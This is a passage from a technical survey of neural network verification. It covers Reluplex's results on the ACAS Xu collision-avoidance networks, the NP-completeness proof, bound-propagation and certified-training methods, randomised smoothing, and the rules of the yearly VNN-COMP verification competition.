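| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder approaching head-on: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
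| 4. Slower aircraft directly ahead: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder close on the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large separation in height: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | | |
| 8. Large separation in height after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
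| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, other network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The hours and splits exclude runs that timed out. Of 171 combinations of a network and a property, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The 166 completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. Property 3 needed about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2^300. Property 7 covers every bearing, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet, which helps explain why it was so hard.

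The counterexample for property 8 was a real error, in which the network's advisory differed from the table's. The designers had already noticed this in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was wrong, even though two of the people involved had designed the system.

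Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five input points of one network. At one point, they found a counterexample when each input could change by up to 0.05 and proved there was none for 0.025. The time depended heavily on the size of the region. At another point, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, and a proof for 0.1 took about four hours. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but this doubled the number of ReLUs and worked only for small networks.

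### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues explained the difficulty by proving that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems.

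The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this formula as an example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the four variables makes the whole formula true. For formulas of this shape, with three terms in each bracket, the problem was already known to be NP-complete. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network then needs only three building blocks:

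- "not p" becomes 1 − p
- "p or q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)
- "and" becomes the sum of the brackets

If at least one term in a bracket is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the bracket gives 1. If all three terms are 0, the bracket gives 0. The sum is therefore 3 exactly when all three brackets are true, for instance when X2 is 1 and the other variables are 0. A verifier that can decide whether this network's output ever reaches 3 can also decide whether the formula can be true.

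There is one complication, which is that a network accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms in each bracket add up to 1.5 and the bracket gives 1, so even a formula that can never be true would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added another block to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets through every value in between. They replaced it with

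ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required the result to be zero, which happens only if x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but had not shown that whenever counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off state of each ReLU as the proposed solution. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly and which always has a short solution if it has any.

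The theorem therefore stands, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved quickly no matter how large the rest of the network is. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one that encodes a difficult formula. The organisers of the yearly competition now use such formulas to test verifiers for mistakes, because they already know the right answers. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 formulas, half of which can be satisfied.

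### Other verifiers from the same months

Three other groups published verifiers between October 2016 and November 2017. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, were interested in image classifiers for self-driving cars. Their program, DLV, moves through the region around an image in small steps and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any step changes the classification. It then repeats the search in the hidden layers, using steps fine enough to reproduce those of the previous layer.

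DLV did not depend on ReLUs and worked on far larger networks than Reluplex did. Huang and colleagues applied it to classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* notes that the method needs a lot of computation but can handle VGG16, a large image classifier.

DLV's guarantee was weaker, however. It is certain to find an adversarial example only if its steps are too small for the classification to change and change back within one. Digital images have a natural smallest step, since each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, but trying every combination is impractical. Huang and colleagues therefore changed only selected pixels or neurons and treated groups of them as independent. They also conceded that computing small enough steps is not practical in general. Katz and colleagues objected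 that a network could misbehave between the points that DLV checks, as the altered example network does with its hidden spike.

Rüdiger Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also split ReLUs into cases but first enclosed each one in a triangle. If b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f ≤ u·(b − l) / (u − l)

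These are linear inequalities, so a linear program can use them for the whole network before any splitting. In the example network, b1 and b2 lie between −2 and 2, so f1 is at most b1/2 + 1 and f2 at most b2/2 + 1. Adding these gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This is tighter than the interval bound of 4 but does not prove y ≤ 2.5, so the search would have to continue. Ehlers used the triangles to work out which other ReLUs must be on or off after each split. The method is complete, and Ehlers tested it on a network that predicts collisions between vehicles and on a small digit classifier. Like Reluplex, it could not handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

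Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake of MIT translated the network into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. They described the method in November 2017, and the final version appeared in 2019 as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Each ReLU gets a switch a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a and f ≤ b − l·(1 − a)

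These conditions force f to equal b when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. Solvers such as Gurobi usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which quickly gives an upper limit, and then split into cases where needed.

Katz and colleagues had used almost the same encoding when they tested Gurobi, but with one very large constant in place of u and −l, which makes the quick upper limit much looser. For the example network, that limit is 1,001 with a constant of 1,000, but only 3 with the true limits of −2 and 2. Tjeng and colleagues spent much of their effort calculating tight limits before starting the solver, and reported that their program was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the best earlier ones at finding the smallest adversarial change.

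For one MNIST classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that there were none for the rest. Some of their networks had more than 100,000 ReLUs, but most of these could not switch within the small region around an image, so the method had far fewer to split. The method remained slow when many ReLUs could switch. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

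### Why 2017

Reluplex alone cannot explain the boom, because four groups published different methods within about 13 months, one of them before Reluplex. The groups must have had some reasons in common for working on the problem.

The switch from sigmoids to ReLUs is the best technical explanation for the advance, because Reluplex, Ehlers's program and the mixed-integer encoding all depend on a ReLU's two linear cases, although Huang and colleagues' method did not need ReLUs. But ReLUs were already common by 2012, when AlexNet used them, so the switch made the advance possible but does not explain why it came in 2017.

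Better solvers were also part of the reason. The Stanford team built Reluplex on GLPK, an open-source simplex program, and used splitting techniques that logic solvers had refined over years. But existing solvers did badly when Katz and colleagues tried them unchanged, and Gurobi became competitive only after Tjeng and colleagues improved the encoding. The knowledge researchers gained from building solvers seems to have mattered more than the finished programs.

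Adversarial examples gave all these groups a reason to start. In the July 2018 lectures *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) argued for verification on the grounds that defences had repeatedly failed. Self-driving cars probably helped motivate researchers too, because they made the danger easy to imagine. Huang and colleagues mention them in the first lines of their paper, but none of the four groups verified the network of an actual self-driving car.

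Intel partly funded Reluplex, and a British research council supported Huang and colleagues through a mobile autonomy grant that covered autonomous machines in general. This shows that funders were interested, but not that funding started the work.

The ACAS Xu benchmark probably did a lot for later research, though it cannot have caused the first papers, since Reluplex introduced it. Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online, so other researchers could test new verifiers on the same networks and compare times. Bak and Tran (2022) write in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the system spurred a large body of verification research. The evidence suggests that ReLUs made the problem manageable, adversarial examples made it urgent, and ACAS Xu helped the field grow once it had begun.

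### Marabou and the benchmark in 2026

Katz and a larger team replaced Reluplex with Marabou in 2019. Marabou also handles other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several values, and can divide a problem among many processors. Version 2.0, from 2024, added smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition, but its developers contributed one set of test problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the original algorithm, using it to verify convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images.

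The ACAS Xu networks remain a standard test. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) calls them the most widely used reference implementation, but proposes compressing the lookup table with decision diagrams instead of neural networks. In the competition, the first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each problem has a limit of 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours.

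In 2026, the verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and vibecheck solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. These included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. In 2017, Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since the three verifiers ran on machines with graphics processors. Nine of the 13 entrants solved at least 95% of the problems, so the set no longer separates the best verifiers. Another set in the competition includes ACAS Xu networks that a program has rewritten to be harder to verify without changing what they compute.

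Solving all 186 problems does not show that the system prevents collisions. Each property concerns a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran analysed such series for a simplified version of the system. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They concluded that the prototype was unsafe even under these favourable conditions.

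## Faster bounds and provably robust training from 2018

Complete verifiers such as Reluplex could take hours to check a single robustness property. From late 2017, several groups gave up completeness for speed. Their verifiers check an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs, so they remain sound but must return "unknown" when the approximation is too loose to prove the property.

Faster bounds also let researchers begin training networks to be easy to verify. Training repeats the same calculation many times for each of thousands of images, so it can include a bound that needs only a few passes through the network, but not a verifier that takes hours per image.

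### The linear relaxation of a ReLU

Most of the new methods relied on the upper side of the triangle that Ehlers drew around each ReLU. Let z be the sum that enters the ReLU and h its output, and suppose z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, so the bend falls inside the range.

In that case, we can draw a straight line from the left end of the graph, (l, 0), to the right end, (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l. The graph of the ReLU is flat and then turns upwards, so it never goes above this line:

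h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The error is largest at the bend, where the true value is 0 and the line is at −u·l/(u − l). The error is 1 for a range from −2 to 2, but only 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1. The relaxation is therefore much more accurate for the small regions considered in local robustness than for large ones.

For the example network, the line gives h ≤ z/2 + 1 for each hidden neuron and therefore y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, as with Ehlers's program. Because 3 is above 2.5, an incomplete verifier stops there and returns "unknown", while Ehlers's program could go on to split the ReLUs into cases.

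The method does better on a small region. Suppose again that the network raises an alarm when y is greater than 1, and take the point (0.4, 0.1). If each input moves by at most 0.1, the two sums stay between 0.3 and 0.7 and between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ReLUs stay active, so y = 2·x1, which is at most 1, and the network raises no alarm. The method therefore proves robustness for changes of up to 0.1, which is the exact limit. Interval arithmetic adds 0.7 and 0.5 to get an upper bound of 1.2, and can prove robustness only for changes of up to 0.05.

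Deeper networks also need lines below the graph, because a negative weight turns a neuron's lower limit into an upper limit for the next layer. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The verifier starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, simplifies, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The maximum is then easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its range. To get l and u for every neuron, the verifier first does the same calculation for each hidden layer in turn.

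### How the first methods differed

These constraints form a linear program, but solving one for every image and every wrong class takes too long. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, avoided this by using duality. Multiplying valid inequalities by nonnegative numbers and adding them up gives another valid inequality. The proof of y ≤ 3 above does this with the two upper lines and x1 ≤ 1, each multiplied by 1. The best multipliers give the exact maximum of the linear program, while others give a looser limit that is still correct. Wong and Kolter showed how to calculate reasonably good multipliers in one backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like backpropagation.

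Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, worked at the same time on networks with one hidden layer. They limited how steeply the output can rise. If each input moves by at most ε, the output rises by at most ε times the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes. In the example network, each ReLU has a slope s between 0 and 1, so y has slope s1 + s2 with respect to x1 and s1 − s2 with respect to x2. At the centre of the square y is 0, and ε = 1 reaches the edges, so

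y ≤ the largest value of |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2| = 2

With two neurons, we can find this maximum by trying the four extreme combinations of slopes. Each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, so Raghunathan and her co-authors replaced the unknown numbers with vectors of length at most 1. This gives a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem with efficient algorithms. For the example network, the limit becomes 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. The same three researchers soon extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). The new bounds were tighter than earlier ones, but general-purpose semidefinite solvers are slow on large problems.

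At ETH Zurich, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks in *AI2*. This established technique from program analysis runs a program on a whole set of values at once and keeps an over-approximation of the results. The group described AI2 as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks, and it could handle convolutional ones. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented its successor, DeepZ, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ represents the possible values with a zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel. For a ReLU, this means enclosing the graph between two parallel lines, z/2 and z/2 + 1 in the example. DeepZ also accounted for rounding errors, which Reluplex had not fully done. Singh and colleagues reported a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons for changes of up to 0.1 per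 pixel, at an average of 133 seconds per run.

Parallel lines are convenient, but they can make the bounds looser than necessary. In the example network they give y ≥ x1, which allows y to be as low as −1, although a sum of ReLUs is never negative. Using h = 0 as the lower line instead gives the exact limit, y ≥ 0. Two methods introduced at about the same time choose the lower line separately for each neuron. Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh, Gehr and colleagues published DeepPoly in January 2019. The usual rule is to pick slope 0 if u is smaller than −l and slope 1 if it is larger, because that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. CROWN proved robustness for changes up to 26% larger than the best earlier method with parallel lines could, and it needed about a minute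 on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

CROWN also works for smooth activation functions. Between 0 and 2, for instance, the sigmoid gets less steep as it rises, so CROWN can bound it from above with a tangent and from below with the line joining its two ends. If the tangent touches the curve at z = 1, the two lines are never more than 0.05 apart. In Pulina and Tacchella's staircase from 2010, a single box covering the same stretch of the curve would have to be at least 0.38 high.

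Most of these methods are similar despite their different starting points, except for the semidefinite approach. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that changing the slopes of the lower lines turns Wong and Kolter's backward pass into CROWN's calculation. α,β-CROWN, which has dominated the yearly competition, grew out of CROWN.

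### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues found that these methods, which all use lines around single neurons, have little left to gain from better lines. The tightest convex region around the graph of one ReLU is Ehlers's triangle, and no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region can do better than a linear program that uses all the triangles. They also proved that switching to the dual problem does not give tighter bounds.

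In the example network this limit is 3. At the point (1, 0), both sums are 1, and the triangles allow both hidden neurons to be 1.5, although the real value of each is 1. Any convex region that contains the whole graph must also allow 1.5, so no choice of lines can bring the limit down to 2.5.

Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by solving the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for two MNIST networks of the same size, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. An attack gives a lower limit on the share of test images an attacker can get misclassified, and the verifiers give upper limits.

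| How the network was trained | Attack | Exact solver, one hour per image | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on adversarial examples | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on Wong and Kolter's bound | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first network, the extra computing lowered the upper bound by only about ten percentage points, leaving it far above the exact solver's. For the second, even the fast bound was close to the true value. The barrier is thus a serious problem for a network that somebody else has trained, but a much smaller one for a network trained with the verifier's bound.

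The barrier applies only to methods that treat the sum z as a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by looking at the separate inputs of each neuron. In the example network, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, so

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ x2 + 1 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. Each inequality concerns only one neuron, but it uses information that is lost when the inputs are added together. In the paper's experiments, a fast method based on such inequalities verified more than the best possible triangle method. Other ways past the barrier include semidefinite programs, constraints that cover several neurons at once, and splitting the problem into cases, as complete verifiers do.

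### Training on the bound

Adversarial training relies on an attack to find the most harmful change to each image, and the attack may miss it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of an image of an eight. A strong attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to make the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

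Certified training uses an upper limit on the worst loss instead:

minimise over the weights the average of [ a proven upper limit on the loss for any change of at most ε per pixel ]

Raghunathan and colleagues argued that training against an upper limit on the worst case is safer than training against an attack. When an attack misses the worst case, the network looks more robust than it is, and training may drift towards weights on which the attack fails. A loose upper limit makes the network look less robust than it is, so training moves away from weights that are hard to verify.

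Their MNIST network had an ordinary error rate of 4.2% and a proof that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise it above 35%. Wong and Kolter lowered the proven limit to 5.82% with a convolutional network. The strongest attack they tried produced an error rate of 4.11%, so the true worst-case rate lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. On a network with ordinary training, the attack produced an error rate of 81.68%, and their method could not prove that any image was robust. Training their robust network took five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

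The next step seemed to be training with tighter bounds. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks with several kinds of over-approximation, and concluded, as others had, that more precise ones were worth their cost. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind then got better results with interval arithmetic, the crudest bound of all. If a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and can move by up to r in either direction, its sums have

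midpoints Wμ + b and ranges |W|r

where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. This costs about as much as running the network twice. For each image, the program takes the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class, and calculates the loss as if all of these could occur together.

These are the certified accuracies that they reported, next to earlier results that they cited for comparison:

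| Images and limit per pixel | Earlier result | Interval training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.89% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% |

Gowal and colleagues' main explanation is that the network adapts to the bound. Intervals are loose when a network relies on effects that cancel, as the example network does with x2. A network with the single hidden neuron ReLU(2·x1) has the same maximum of 2, and intervals give it exactly because no effects cancel. Training on intervals favours weights that avoid such cancellation. After this training, intervals alone certified an accuracy of 91.79% on MNIST at 0.3, and an exact solver raised this only to 91.95%.

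Intervals also helped because they were fast to compute. On a small MNIST network, one round of training took 3.5 seconds with intervals and two minutes with the method of Wong and his colleagues. This speed let Gowal and colleagues try many more settings and train a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, which was too large for the slower method. They also found that training became unstable unless they started with ordinary images and raised ε slowly.

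The adaptation explains why a crude bound did little harm, but not why it did better than a tight one. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the bound from the effects of larger networks and more careful tuning. The tighter method still did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and Gowal and colleagues observed that it generally worked better for small changes. The evidence supports intervals as the best practical choice for large changes in 2018, but not the broader claim that loose bounds are better for training.

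### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods gave useful guarantees for classifiers of full-size ImageNet photographs. Interval training reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% on ImageNet, but only with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and changes of at most 1/255.

Randomised smoothing sidesteps the difficulty by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. This majority vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the proof is about it and not about the original network. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to derive a robustness guarantee from the idea. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that one can guarantee from the vote alone:

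R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common class, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change whose length ‖r‖₂ is less than R.

Suppose that σ = 0.5, the network calls 90% of the noisy copies a cat, and the remaining 10% all go to one other class. Then

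R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A change of this length could alter 1,000 values by about five of the 255 shades each.

The proof uses the worst-case network that would still produce these votes. That network would divide all possible images by a flat boundary, 1.28 × σ = 0.64 away from the image, and classify everything on the image's side as a cat. As the image moves towards the boundary, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and cats keep their majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. For any other network with the same votes, the image can move at least as far before cats lose their majority.

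Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit p for the true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is greater than 0.5, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

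The guarantee is statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be false. The method is therefore not strictly sound by the definition in the first section, whereas the bounds of Wong and Kolter or CROWN are sound apart from rounding errors. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the method cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8 × σ.

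Classifying an image with the smoothed classifier also requires sampling. With 100 noisy copies per image, the classifier gave no answer for 12% of ImageNet photographs, and with 10,000 copies, it gave none for 1%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause this far more often with changes inside the certified radius.

In return, the method works for any network, however large. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a standard network with 50 layers, trained on noisy images, and needed 110 seconds per certificate:

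| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are not comparable with a limit per pixel. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by only about a third of one shade. A certificate for a change of 8/255 per pixel would need a radius of about 12. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that added adversarial training or used other kinds of noise to cover regions of different shapes, as well as a series of negative results about smoothing.

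### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The MNIST figures were already high by the end of 2018, so CIFAR-10 shows the progress of certified training more clearly. The 2026 figures below are for networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained and contributed to that year's competition. Kaulen calls the networks state of the art, and Ladner and colleagues list the networks' results.

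| Images and limit per pixel | Year and training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2018, semidefinite bound | 95.8% | 65% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2017, Wong and Kolter's bound | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2018, intervals | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2018, intervals | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2026, Kaulen's network | 83.54% | 66.04% |
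| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2018, intervals | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2026, Kaulen's network | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Progress has been substantial for small changes. At 2/255, the 2026 network classifies about as many unaltered images correctly as Gowal and colleagues' best undefended network did in 2018 (83.34%). At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 3.45 percentage points in eight years. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the better of Kaulen's two networks has an ordinary accuracy of 41.89% and a certified accuracy of 28.35% for changes of up to 1/255.

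The main objection to certified training is still that it lowers ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network mislabels more than four in ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of them correctly, but its robustness is unproven. For most uses, a guarantee that will hold against every future attack is not worth losing about 36 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

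Part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a network that must ignore small differences cannot use them to tell classes apart. But the networks without proofs keep far more of their accuracy while resisting known attacks, so much of the loss must come from making robustness provable. One mechanism, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that training on the bound of Wong and colleagues sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a simpler network than its size suggests.

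A slow verifier can also lower the certified accuracy. At 2/255, Kaulen trained a wider version of the network, which has a higher ordinary accuracy of 85.37% but a lower certified accuracy of 60.28%. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the test images for this network, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A faster verifier could raise the certified accuracy without changing the weights. At 8/255 it would hardly help, since only 1.34% of the verification queries for the network in the table timed out.

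## The yearly verification competition, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, engineers had many verifiers to choose from but no reliable way to compare them. Researchers tested each new method on networks they chose themselves, and they could spend more time tuning it than tuning the rival programs. Brix and colleagues give this as the reason for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its organisers trace it to a 2019 workshop and have held it every year since 2020.

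### From the teams' own computers to rented ones

In 2020, eight teams ran their verifiers on five benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as proving one image classifier robust on each of 100 images. The organisers called the event a "friendly competition" and named no winner. Picking one fairly would have been very hard because the teams used their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. Only one team tried all three kinds of network.

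In 2021 the organisers began running every verifier on computers rented from Amazon. Each team chose between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor, and supplied scripts to install and run its program. The scripts often needed several rounds of debugging. In 2022 a website automated the process, so teams could test their programs as often as they liked on the machines used for the final. According to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, all but one of the machines cost about three dollars an hour.

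The participants propose most of the benchmarks, and since 2022 outsiders have been able to propose them too. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Another benchmark, safeNLP, uses networks that recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its developers turned each sentence into 30 numbers, drew a box around the numbers for its paraphrases, and asked whether the network classifies everything in the box correctly.

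Brix, Bak and colleagues explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that teams must fix their settings before the final test problems become public. A script generates many of these problems at random, for example by drawing new images from a test set, so teams know the networks in advance but not the exact problems.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

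Since 2021, every problem has come as two files. One file contains the network in ONNX, a common format that stores a network's operations and weights. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, which states the conditions a counterexample must meet.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no exact grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different files. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, and people had to work around this. In one benchmark, for example, the permitted output depended on the input. VNN-LIB could not express this, so the benchmark's proposers added connections that copied the input values into the network's output.

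Roy and colleagues removed many of these limits in version 2.0. This version has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means, which they also wrote out in the proof tool Agda. A file can now refer to several networks, to networks with several inputs and outputs, and to values in hidden layers. It also states which type of number is used, and the type "real" lets a verifier calculate as if the network used exact numbers.

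Take the property that raising x1 never lowers y in the example network. It compares two runs of the same network, so it needs two copies. Apart from a line with the version number, the file could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] V[0]))
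(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] W[0]))
```

The last three lines describe a counterexample, in which the first copy has a larger x1, the same x2 and a smaller output than the second. None exists, because both hidden sums grow with x1. Under the old format, users had to merge the two copies into one larger network. The line "equal-to f" now marks the copies as identical, so the verifier can reuse limits calculated for one on the other.

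In 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came with a version 2.0 file, and four in the second track came only in that version. Most verifiers could read most of the new files and used the old ones for the rest. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

### How the scoring works

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and "unknown" earns nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2021 and 2022 and is now 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Guessing raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right, up from about 91% under the old penalty. In practice the threshold is lower, because the organisers usually notice a wrong claim that a property holds only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

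The organisers then convert each verifier's points on a benchmark into a percentage of the best verifier's points and add up the percentages, so every benchmark has the same weight. In 2026, safeNLP had 1,080 problems and a benchmark with the image classifier VGGNet16 had 18, so one VGGNet16 problem could count about 60 times as much as one safeNLP problem.

The competition used to give two extra points to the fastest verifier on each problem and one extra point to the second fastest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers dropped this bonus in 2025. Any correct answer within the time limit now earns the same number of points.

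### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine the fast bounds from the previous section with splitting into cases. This is branch and bound, a general technique from optimisation. Reluplex and Ehlers's program already split ReLUs into cases, and in 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues described such verifiers as versions of one scheme:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the output for the whole input region. If it meets the property, stop.
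2. Look for a counterexample. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing one ReLU as on in one case and off in the other.
4. Repeat the procedure for each case until none is left.

This description lets researchers improve the bounds and the splitting rule separately. Splitting the input region works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks of 2017. For image networks, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split ReLUs instead.

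For the example network, the straight line above each ReLU gave a limit of 3, which is too high to prove y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound continues from there:

| Case | Upper limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| the whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on h1 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so h1 is off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
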